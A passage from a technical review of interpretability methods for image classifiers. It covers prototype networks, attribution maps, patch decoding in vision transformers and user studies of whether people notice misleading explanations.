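On the bird photographs, the accuracy of a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. The accuracy of ProtoViT, the network whose bird prototypes Baniecki and Biecek replaced with cars, fell from 82.5% to 0.7%. Part of the drop must have occurred because these networks had never processed a fragment alone. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on isolated regions. ProtoPNet recovered only to 54.3% and ProtoViT to 15.4%, but PDiscoFormer, which divides each bird into a fixed set of parts,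 rose from 55.9% to 85.1%, compared with 88.8% originally. Its regions contained nearly enough evidence to identify the species, even though the original network had not relied on them alone.

A second test replaces a region's own pixels with the image's mean colour. In five part-based and prototype networks, 66% to 86% of the evidence credited to the region remained. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that this evidence came from the rest of the image. That can't be the whole explanation for ProtoViT, because the evidence changed by only 9.8% when they removed the other regions instead. The same information may be present in both places, or the similarity score may stay high for almost any patch, including a blank one. The retraining results are better evidence of leakage because they don't depend on the scale of the score.

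### Tracing a match back through the backbone

These tests show that a box leaves evidence out, but they don't show where the evidence is. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compares enlargement with two methods that work backwards through the network. *SmoothGrads* averages the slope of the similarity score over ten noisy copies of the image, and Xu-Darme and colleagues multiply the result by the pixel values. *Prototypical relevance propagation*, or PRP, starts with the similarity at the best-matching cell and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs by how much each contributed.

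Both are attribution methods, which are not guaranteed to be right in general, so the researchers tested them by blacking out the pixels that each map ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and recording how much of the similarity at the same cell remained. If a map is good, the similarity should fall quickly as these pixels are blacked out. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a shorter version of the study, adds a map of random values for comparison. The table gives the average share of similarity that remained, first for the prototypes' own pictures and then for patches of test images.

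| Network on birds | Enlargement | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

With ProtoTree, enlargement was barely better than choosing pixels at random, but it did much better with ProtoPNet, where the gap between methods was small. One likely reason is that ProtoPNet's photographs were cropped to the bird, so a highlighted region was more likely to fall on it.

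Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted progressively more of the image in the order given by PRP. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after less than 2% of the image was deleted. For ProtoPNet with VGG19 and for ProtoTree, this took about 7%. The researchers take these areas as an indication of how much of the image a match uses, but the areas probably understate it. Deleting the eye might ruin a match that also depended on the plumage and the sky, so a small deletion can show that some pixels are necessary without showing that the others are irrelevant.

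PRP is not always better than enlargement. Carmichael and colleagues also ran the deletion test in reverse, starting from a random image and restoring pixels in the order each map ranked them. With a ResNet-18, PRP recovered the original similarity after 25% of the pixels were restored, and enlargement after 97%. With a ResNet-50, PRP needed every pixel and did slightly worse than enlargement overall. These results do not overturn the deletion results, because both backbones were cut off at an intermediate layer and a mostly random image is unlike anything in a network's training data. But a method validated on one network still needs to be checked on others.

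### Boxes that miss the bird

CUB-200-2011 comes with an outline of the bird in every photograph. Xu-Darme and colleagues used these outlines to count the patches that seemed to be about the background, meaning those with less than 5% of their area on the bird. Again, the first figure is for prototypes and the second for test patches.

| Network | Enlargement | SmoothGrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
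| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.3% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 0.9% / 6.1% | 1.4% / 8.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

With PRP, only one of ProtoTree's roughly 200 prototypes seemed to be about branches and sky. ProtoTree's standard display gives the impression that more than a third of the prototypes, and over half of the matches, are about them. Xu-Darme and colleagues call this a "false sense of bias".

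The researchers are right that enlargement is a poor reason to fault the network, given its results on the deletion test. But the 0.5% figure doesn't completely rule out a problem with the network. The patches from PRP cover 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels, and a patch counted as being on the bird if roughly 50 of those pixels were, so a patch with nine tenths of its area on a branch would have passed. For ProtoTree's test patches, an average of 65% of the similarity remained as the researchers deleted PRP's top pixels, so much of the evidence may lie outside the patch.

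With ProtoPNet, the backbone made more difference than the mapping method. Under PRP, 10.0% of prototypes missed the bird with VGG19, compared with 1.4% with ResNet-50. The figures for VGG19 stay high with every map, so some of those prototypes probably do respond to the background. The gap between the backbones may not be due to architecture, because the ResNet-50 was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, and the VGG19 on ImageNet. Xu-Darme and colleagues accept that the pretrained features could explain the gap.

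### A yellow square that the boxes missed

Enlargement can also make a network look better than it is. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) pasted a yellow square, like a sticky note, onto every stop sign in a training set of traffic-sign photographs. A ProtoPNet trained on these photographs recognised 100% of test stop signs with the square and 6.5% of those without it.

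None of the ten enlarged maps for the stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though two came close. Gautam and colleagues deleted those two, as an engineer relying on the maps would. Accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6%, which looked like success, but it rose to 88.8% when they retrained the head on the remaining eight prototypes. Accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The remaining eight had also encoded the square, and the head could use it once its weights were retrained.

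A box can therefore make a classifier seem to rely on the background when it doesn't, or hide the fact that it does. The simplified cases below, in which all the evidence lies in one place, show how the two pixel tests respond to these errors.

| Box | Evidence | Deleting the pixels in the box | Changing the pixels outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bird | In the box | Similarity falls | No effect |
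| On a branch | On the bird | Little effect | Similarity falls |
| On the bird | In the background | Little effect | Similarity falls |

If the map highlights a branch that the network didn't rely on, deleting the branch will have little effect. Changing the pixels outside the box shows whether the box leaves out evidence. But the last two rows give the same results, so neither test can distinguish a network that doesn't use the background but has a misplaced box from one that does use it. To tell them apart, an engineer has to change only the background, using an outline of the object, or compare photographs with and without the suspected cue, as Gautam and colleagues did with the square. A more accurate map can suggest which cue to test. In a set of photographs where some horses appeared with a photographer's watermark, the enlarged map highlighted a corner containing both grass and text,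 while PRP picked out the text.

A map can highlight the right place without showing what the label depends on. In another version of the experiment, only half of the training stop signs had the square. PRP showed all ten prototypes responding to the square, some more strongly than others, yet the network still recognised 94.6% of clean stop signs.

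## Surveys of trained models: how far explanations vary at similar accuracy

Gautam and colleagues trained their traffic-sign network to rely on a yellow square, so its misleading maps show that explanations can fail but not how often they do. To estimate this, researchers can apply the same explanation method to many trained networks and compare the results with each network's accuracy.

### Decoding a class from each patch

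A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each one by a vector called a *token*. It adds a *class token*, which collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. In most of these classifiers, the head computes the class scores from the final class token alone. *Patch decoding* also applies this head to every patch token. If the picture shows an elephant, each patch gets its own elephant score, and the scores form a map. The method is popular because it needs no gradients or extra training.

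Users expect the patches that show the elephant to score highest. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on pictures in which the outline of the object is known. For each picture, they averaged the score of the correct class over the object's patches, which gives $S_{\text{obj}}$, and over all other patches, which gives $S_{\text{bg}}$. Their measure $\mathcal{A}$ is the percentage of pictures for which

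$$S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}.$$

They call a network *aligned* if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least 66.7%, *inverted* if it is below 33.3%, and *unexplainable* in between. An inverted map still contains information about where the object is, but users have to know it is inverted to read it backwards. Otherwise they will look in the wrong place almost every time.

### Similar accuracy, opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues measured 25 classifiers and 41 networks trained to match pictures with captions. Of the classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. In the names below, the letter gives the network's size (small, base or large) and the number gives the patch width in pixels.

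| Classifier | Accuracy | $\mathcal{A}$ | Type of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 98.4% | Aligned |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6% | 92.2% | Aligned |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 92.6% | 63.5% | Unexplainable |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | 92.4% | 6.4% | Inverted |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6% | 1.4% | Inverted |

ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 differ by less than a percentage point in accuracy, but their maps are almost perfectly opposed. Two versions of ViT-B/16 share the same architecture, but one produces inverted maps. That version was trained with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for weights that keep the training error low even when the weights change slightly. The two training recipes may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that this method caused the inversion.

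Size doesn't explain the pattern either. The tiny and small DeiT networks are inverted, but the base one is aligned. In the DINOv2 family, $\mathcal{A}$ is 96.7% for the small network, 94.4% for the base, 63.5% for the large and 75.6% for the giant. Some versions have *registers*, extra tokens in which the network can store information about the whole picture. With registers, $\mathcal{A}$ is higher for the giant DINOv2 (96.8%) but lower for the large one (41.1%).

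A single value of $\mathcal{A}$ can also hide differences between classes. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, pictures of animals were unexplainable and other pictures were aligned. One layer earlier, the pictures of animals were inverted.

Schaffer and colleagues checked two technical explanations. The first was vector length, since longer token vectors can make negative scores more negative. They recomputed the scores for the four inverted classifiers with cosine similarity, which ignores length, and all four stayed inverted. The second was DINOv2's head, which takes the average of the patch tokens as well as the class token, making patches awkward to decode. They trained new heads that use only the class token, and every DINOv2 network kept its type of map.

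The networks trained on captions were more uniform. All 41 were inverted, with $\mathcal{A}$ between 1.5% and 22.5%. The best known is CLIP, for which patch decoding compares each patch with the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name; CLIP-B/16 scored 2.0%. Earlier researchers had noticed inverted maps in CLIP and treated them as a defect to repair. Schaffer and colleagues reply that nothing in the training requires the maps to be aligned.

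### What tips a training run

To find out what determines the type of map, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data. Each picture was 20 pixels wide and consisted of random noise, except for an 8-pixel square that held the object. The noise was independent of the class, so the class could be identified only from the object. They used 66 versions of a classification task and 81 versions of a matching task similar to CLIP's, and trained on each version three times from different random starts.

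The strongest influence was how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background's.

| Variation of object relative to background | Classifiers | Matching networks |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower | Mostly aligned | Mostly inverted |
| About equal | Mostly unexplainable | Mostly aligned |
| Much higher | Mostly inverted | Mostly inverted |

These are only tendencies, since changing the random start while keeping the data and settings fixed sometimes changed the type of map. For one version of the matching task, the three runs produced all three types. Networks trained on the same task performed about equally well. Where the maps were most clearly aligned or inverted, nearly all the classifiers were close to 100% accurate.

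The inverted classifiers' maps gave the highest scores to patches of pure noise, which contained no evidence about the class, so an inverted map doesn't prove that a network relies on the background. The experiments don't show why the relative variation has this effect, and it is hard to say what the corresponding quantity would be in a photograph.

### One optimal classifier, three maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be the best possible one and still have any of the three types of map. Their toy picture is a row of $N$ numbers. One of them, at a random position, is the object, and its distribution depends on the class. The others are background noise. Write $u_{i,n}$ for the evidence that position $n$ holds an object of class $i$. It is proportional to how much more probable the number there would be as an object of that class than as background. The optimal score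 for class $i$ is

$$\log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} u_{i,n},$$

where $\beta_i$ is a constant that depends on how common and how variable the class is.

A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly:

1. Each patch token starts with the evidence $u_{i,n}$ in a channel for class $i$. The class token starts with zero there.
2. The attention layer gives every token equal weight and adds $\alpha v_i$ to that channel of every token, where $\alpha$ is a number set by the layer's weights. The class token now holds $\alpha v_i$, and each patch token holds $u_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$.
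3. The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$.

For the class token, $\alpha$ cancels and the result is the optimal score. When patch decoding applies the same head to a patch token, the result is

$$\log\left(v_i + \frac{u_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i,$$

which still depends on $\alpha$. Suppose a picture has three positions, with evidence of 8 at the object and 1 at each of the other two, so that $v_i = 10$. The table shows the values before the logarithm, which doesn't change their order.

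| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 11 |
| −1 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.08 | 10.01 |

When $\alpha$ is −1, a patch's score reflects the evidence everywhere except in that patch, so it is lowest at the object. On average, the map is aligned for every positive $\alpha$ and inverted for every $\alpha$ of −1 or less. Between −1 and 0, the logarithm may be undefined. As $\alpha$ moves further from 0 in either direction, the differences between patches disappear. The results hold only on average because a background number can happen to look more like an object than the object does.

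All these networks give the same class scores for every input, so neither training on the labels nor testing the outputs can favour one over another. Earlier, stretching a classifier's features and adjusting its head similarly changed the nearest stored example without changing the class scores. This case is more awkward for a user because the two maps highlight opposite parts of the picture.

The toy network is far simpler than a real one. It needs at least one more dimension than there are classes, and real transformers are often narrower than that. Its head contains a logarithm, while a real head is usually linear. Replacing it with a linear head changes only the exact probabilities, not the predicted class or the three types of map. The proof also doesn't show which type a particular network will learn.

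### One method among several

The survey covers only patch decoding, so it doesn't show that other explanations vary as much. Schaffer and colleagues leave gradient-based methods for future work. ProtoPNet's maps also differ because its class scores come directly from the similarities between patch vectors and prototypes. Reversing those similarities would generally change the scores.

Another measure ranks some of the same families differently. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested how well people could predict where a feature would respond, and DINOv2 scored about eight points lower than CLIP, although the two were similarly accurate. Patch decoding, however, gives aligned maps for most DINOv2 networks and inverted maps for every CLIP network. These results are compatible because the first concerns individual features and the second a class score, but any ranking of these networks by "interpretability"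 must specify the measure.

### Consistency and stability of prototypes

For part-prototype networks, Huang and colleagues introduced two scores in 2022 that later papers still use. Both rely on the 15 body parts annotated in the bird photographs. The *consistency score* is the percentage of prototypes that consistently match the same body part. To test a prototype, Huang and colleagues draw a box 72 pixels wide around its strongest match in each test image of its species and note which parts lie inside. The prototype counts as consistent if the same part is in the box in at least 80% of the images.

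The *stability score* is the pass rate on their random-noise test, in which the box must keep the same parts. The table gives both scores for networks with a ResNet-34 backbone.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
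| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

TesNet is less than four percentage points more accurate than ProtoPNet, but its consistency score is more than three times as high. Across five backbones, only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. Huang and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen pictures are not enough to show that a prototype network is interpretable.

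The scores also have weaknesses. The box comes from an enlarged similarity map, and the enlargement can misplace the evidence, so a prototype may fail because of its map. A box almost a third as wide as the picture may also contain the beak, eye and forehead, so a prototype can pass without being specific to any of them.

### Three prototype networks on four datasets

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net more broadly. They gave all three the same backbone, a ResNet-50 with a 7 by 7 feature grid, which removes one of the main differences between published results. They used 22 metrics, 13 of them new. Some measure how much noise outside the highlighted region, or a slight change to the whole image, alters a network's response. Others measure how different a network's prototypes are from each other, how well they match the object and its parts, and how many of them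 the classifier uses.

Besides the birds and cars, the experiments used two animal datasets, NICO and AWA2. NICO's ten classes were split so that backgrounds differed between training and testing. In AWA2, the network has to list an animal's visible attributes. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of active prototypes per image. A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in that image.

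| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.2% (1,348) | 67.3% (168) | 74.0% (68) |
| Cars | 82.6% (1,198) | 83.3% (170) | 85.8% (69) |
| NICO | 90.0% (16) | 89.9% (3) | 91.4% (71) |
| AWA2 | 43.9% (184) | 46.3% (88) | 62.4% (70) |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on every dataset, and its prototypes were the most distinct from each other and the least sensitive to small changes such as noise and compression. But a ranking of designs by the length of their explanations can reverse from one dataset to the next. On NICO, where accuracies differ by only 1.5 points, PIP-Net had about 20 times as many active prototypes as ProtoPool, while on the birds it had fewer than half as many. One likely reason is that ProtoPNet and ProtoPool had only 50 prototypes in total on NICO, whereas PIP-Net started with 2,048.

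All three networks had low part consistency on the birds, though PIP-Net's was slightly higher. The scores may be low partly because of the measure, which differs from Huang and colleagues'. The published formula averages a prototype's coverage over the list of parts. If that list includes all 15, a prototype that always lands only on the beak scores 1/15, or about 7%. But the pictures also support the finding of low consistency. Even for PIP-Net, Schlinge and colleagues found that a prototype whose meaning seemed clear in one image often failed to match its closest training image.

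They also tried ProtoPNet's *pruning* step, which deletes prototypes that seem to respond to the background. It removed about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes and left the overlap with the background almost unchanged. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which they read as a sign that the deleted prototypes had mattered, but this is weak evidence because the fall is smaller than the variation between training runs.

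The networks were 5% to 10% less accurate on birds and cars than in the original papers, partly because of shorter prototype vectors and, for PIP-Net, a coarser grid. Schlinge and colleagues expected this and wanted to know whether the advertised properties hold when training is imperfect. A carefully tuned network may do better than their results suggest, but many users will not tune theirs carefully.

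### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of explanations

Huang and colleagues report that accuracy tends to increase with consistency and stability. They reason that a network that compares a head with a stomach should make more mistakes. Their table fits this. Within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes also had higher accuracy, and consistency rose during training.

The relationship does not hold in other comparisons from the same paper. Of the five ProtoPNet backbones, the two with the lowest accuracy had the highest consistency. Adding up the class scores of five ProtoTrees raised accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2%, but consistency only from 16.4% to 16.8%. The table may also reflect the order in which the networks were designed, since later designers usually tried to improve both accuracy and prototypes.

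An ablation by Carretero and colleagues gives cleaner evidence, because it changes only part of one design. In their network, prototypes compete for each cell of the grid, and only the best cell for each prototype counts. Removing both mechanisms lowered accuracy only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3% and stability from 75.9% to 65.1%. They also list LucidPPN, a network that learns its prototypes with help from a separate part-finding model. Its consistency is 71.2%, well above their own network's, but it is about four points less accurate.

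Outside prototype networks, accuracy is also a poor guide to a model's explanations. Across Schaffer and colleagues' 25 classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and $\mathcal{A}$ is only about 0.14. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found correlations of −0.48 and −0.60 between ImageNet accuracy and two of its measures of how well people understood features. With only six models, neither correlation was statistically significant, so a real trade-off remains possible.

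*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks of different sizes on two sets of chest X-rays and one set of pet images. It used five explanation methods and measured how well each heatmap matched a region people marked. In most comparisons, larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Pretraining usually raised accuracy but did not consistently improve the match. Some accurate networks had almost none of their positive evidence in the marked region.

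A random heatmap provides a baseline for that last result. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, the marked region covers 1.4% of the picture on average, so a random heatmap would put only about that share of its evidence there. For the pets, the figure is about 30%. A poor match may mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the network is really using something outside the region.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared classifiers of defects in semiconductor wafers. The least accurate, a small vision transformer, had the heatmaps that did best when the researchers deleted or restored the highlighted pixels. It also had an explanation method suited to its architecture, so the result may not be due to the network alone.

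Accuracy and explanation quality can therefore improve together while a designer refines one kind of network. But someone choosing between architectures, backbones or training methods has to measure explanation quality separately from accuracy.

### From frequencies to a single network

Six of the 25 classifiers failed to give aligned maps, which is often enough that a user should check before relying on patch decoding. The networks are not a random sample, since eight of them are versions of DINOv2, so 6 in 25 should not be treated as the probability that another network will fail. An engineer with a few hundred pictures of outlined objects can learn more by computing $\mathcal{A}$ for her own network, separately for each class she cares about.

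Even then, she would know only how the maps behave. Suppose DeiT-S/16 labels a picture "elephant" and gives its highest elephant scores to the grass. The network may have learned that elephants stand on grass, or it may recognise the animal but have weights that happen to give the animal's own patches the lowest scores, as in the toy network when $\alpha$ is −1. An $\mathcal{A}$ of 1.4% and an accuracy of 90.6% are compatible with both explanations. The first was impossible in the artificial pictures because the background was independent of the class, but in photographs the background may depend on the class. To find out which explanation is right, she would have to change only the background, as with ProtoPNet's boxes. She would need the same test for a network with an aligned map.

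## Studies with people: whether viewers notice a misleading explanation

An engineer who doubts an explanation can alter the picture and run the network again. A birdwatcher or a doctor usually has only the display, so the harm from a misleading explanation depends partly on whether they can tell something is wrong with it.

### Accepting the wrong species

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies for *HIVE*, each with 50 participants recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two heatmap methods. GradCAM highlights regions that mattered to an ordinary trained network, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

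In the *agreement task*, participants saw a photograph, one prediction and its explanation, and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. In the *distinction task*, they saw explanations for four different classes and picked the one they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds. They also simplified the prototype displays after pilot studies. Participants evaluating ProtoPNet saw the matched patches without the weights, and those evaluating ProtoTree made only the last two decisions in the tree.

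The table gives the results for bird photographs. The last column covers photographs that the network had classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

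Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet had the widest gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, at about 20 points, so its explanations carried some information about whether a prediction was right.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But they had no group that saw predictions without explanations, because the names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging them. Some participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right. The distinction task is better evidence, since nobody can approve all four options. In that task, participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations still chose wrongly almost half the time.

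With GradCAM, participants' confidence was almost unrelated to how well the heatmap lined up with the object. They still valued explanations enough that, on average, they wanted a model without them to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

Participants also rated how alike the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, which is practically zero. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, and neither was significant. Kim and colleagues expected a negative correlation if people and the network agreed, presumably because they gave the closest match rank 1. Elhadri and colleagues cite the study as showing a clear misalignment, which is fair for ProtoTree. But the p-values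 reported for ProtoPNet are consistent with about ten data points, too few to tell whether −0.52 reflects fairly good agreement or none.

### Why a stated match is easy to confirm

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or has just heard. A prototype display encourages it by presenting two patches as a match. The viewer looks for a resemblance, and two patches of birds usually have something in common. Suppose the viewer compares six properties (hue, brightness, texture, outline, pose and background), and each agrees by chance in a quarter of unrelated pairs. If the properties are independent, at least one will agree in $1 - 0.75^6$, or about 82%, of those pairs. Since the display doesn't specify which property the network used, any that agrees will seem to confirm the match. Elhadri and colleagues point out that rectangular patches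 make this worse, because one rectangle can contain several things.

People treat written explanations much the same way. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read language models' chains of reasoning, some of which contained errors. Those who agreed with the model's answer were less likely to examine the reasoning. Participants who missed an error trusted the model about as much as when the reasoning was sound.

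Researchers can reduce the bias by not telling viewers what matched. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw a prototype and a new image with four lettered regions, and were asked which region, if any, matched the prototype. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to choose between an explanation built from the classes the network activated most strongly and one built from random classes. On ImageNet, participants did significantly better than chance. However, a random class is easy to rule out, and someone who can tell a snake's prototypes from a teapot's may still be unable to distinguish the prototypes of two kinds of snake.

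### Asking about the parts of an explanation separately

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE's design. It tested only two prototype networks, both on the same dataset. It relied on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, and on bird species that the participants did not know. Its rectangles could cover much more than the region the network responded to. It also grouped the prototypes by class and hid their activations, although the network combines activations across all classes.

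Their own experiments used birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They outlined the most active part of each heatmap instead of drawing a rectangle, and admitted only workers who had passed a qualification test. They asked three questions:

- *The prototype*: is the marked region a good reason for saying "this is a bird"?
- *The match*: do the marked regions in the prototype and the new image show the same thing?
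- *The decision*: given the ten strongest matches, with their relative activations and class numbers, which class did the network choose?

The table shows what percentage of prototypes and matches people accepted, and what percentage of decisions they predicted correctly. SPARROW and Deformable ProtoPNet are variants of ProtoPNet. ACE extracts visual concepts from a dataset without classifying anything, and serves as a baseline.

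| Method | Prototype | Match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People approved of nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of the matches that counted most towards its decisions. So even when a prototype clearly shows a bird's head, the network may match it with something other than a head.

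The low figures for matches may not conflict with HIVE, where people accepted most of what they saw, because the two studies asked different questions. Davoodi and colleagues asked only whether two regions were alike and let people answer "none", while HIVE's participants had to judge a prediction. People can probably notice a poor match when someone directs their attention to it. Some of the rejected pairs may have been sensible matches with misplaced outlines, since the outlines came from the same kind of heatmap that failed the location tests.

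The test's design made high figures for decisions easier to reach. The instructions told participants to look at the class numbers, so they could do well by picking the number that appeared most often and with the highest activations, without comparing any pictures. The test also left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's decision. Ten were enough for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. The 96% for ProtoPNet shows that people can follow the head's arithmetic, which supports the score claim but not the claims about location or meaning.

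Davoodi and colleagues also found that TesNet could reach about 88% accuracy on the animals with only one prototype per class, although the prototypes then looked very little like the regions they matched. An image is classified correctly if it is closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if the two don't look alike.

### When people can correct the concepts

Concept bottlenecks give the user something to check, such as whether a sparrow's chest is striped. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants. Because people know some tasks better than others, they ran two groups of studies, one on sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent and the other on telling apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. The table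 gives the participants' accuracy. Figures marked with a tilde were calculated from the others and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | ~69% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% | ~55% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | ~50% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

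With the sparrows, the concepts helped people mainly by getting them to follow the model's labels when those were correct. On the photographs that the model got wrong, people seem to have done best with no help, although none of these differences was significant. The result was better with the emails, where people who saw the model's concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label.

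Participants who could change the sparrow concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They could evidently tell the difference to some extent, but they left two thirds of the errors unchanged even though Bogani and colleagues had chosen photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. About a third of the participants never changed anything. Those who did reached 86%, significantly more than people who saw only the label, but they may also have been more careful.

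Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology a model that was right on seven of ten skin images. When the clinicians changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, more than its accuracy justified. When they changed at least one, they agreed with its original label 66% of the time. Changing concepts may have made them more critical, or they may already have doubted the model in those cases. Those who changed concepts were hardly more accurate, at 78.6% against 78.0%, but the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

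### Clinicians and prototypes

In Gallée, Lisson and colleagues' *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiologists judged 36 lung nodules with help from a model that was wrong by design in half the cases. For each nodule they saw the model's malignancy score alone, that score with scores for attributes such as roundness, or all of these scores with example images. When the model was right, the radiologists did best with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the example images lowered their accuracy, while the attribute scores alone left it about the same. Their confidence in the wrong output tended to rise with the amount of explanation. The sizes of these effects are uncertain with so few radiologists, but one would expect a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis to mislead a doctor.

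Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Ten clinicians made their own estimates, then saw the model's, and later saw its prototypes as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with the prototypes. The second drop was not significant and could be due to practice, since everyone went through the stages in the same order. Nicolson and colleagues also measured the share of cases in which clinicians moved towards the model's estimate if it was more accurate than their own, and did not if it wasn't. The prototypes raised this share only from 65.8% to 69.2%, also not a significant change.

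Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the prototypes, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. Several noticed poor matches. One complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped looking at its predictions, and her error rose by 4.4 days. The model's own average error was only 9.4 days, so ignoring it made her estimates worse. She may have been right about the explanations, but they were a poor guide to whether the model's estimate was accurate.

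In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people made the same mistake when checking chocolates for faults with a system that highlighted where it had found one. When the system correctly detected a fault but highlighted the wrong place, people wrongly judged the chocolate to be fine 29.3% of the time. The paper concludes that showing misplaced highlights may sometimes do more harm than showing none.

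Some results are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with a system that gave detailed clinical reasons than with one that gave none. This doesn't establish that they caught more errors, because the gain could have come from following correct advice more often, as it did with the sparrows. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more relevant. It compared two groups of 25 people watching a simulated racing car, and those who saw prototypes of its decisions were better at anticipating when it would fail.

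### Approval and truth

Studies with people are the only way to find out whether viewers understand an explanation and how much they rely on it. These studies cannot establish whether the explanation accurately describes the model, because participants compare it with their own expectations and never see the model's computation.

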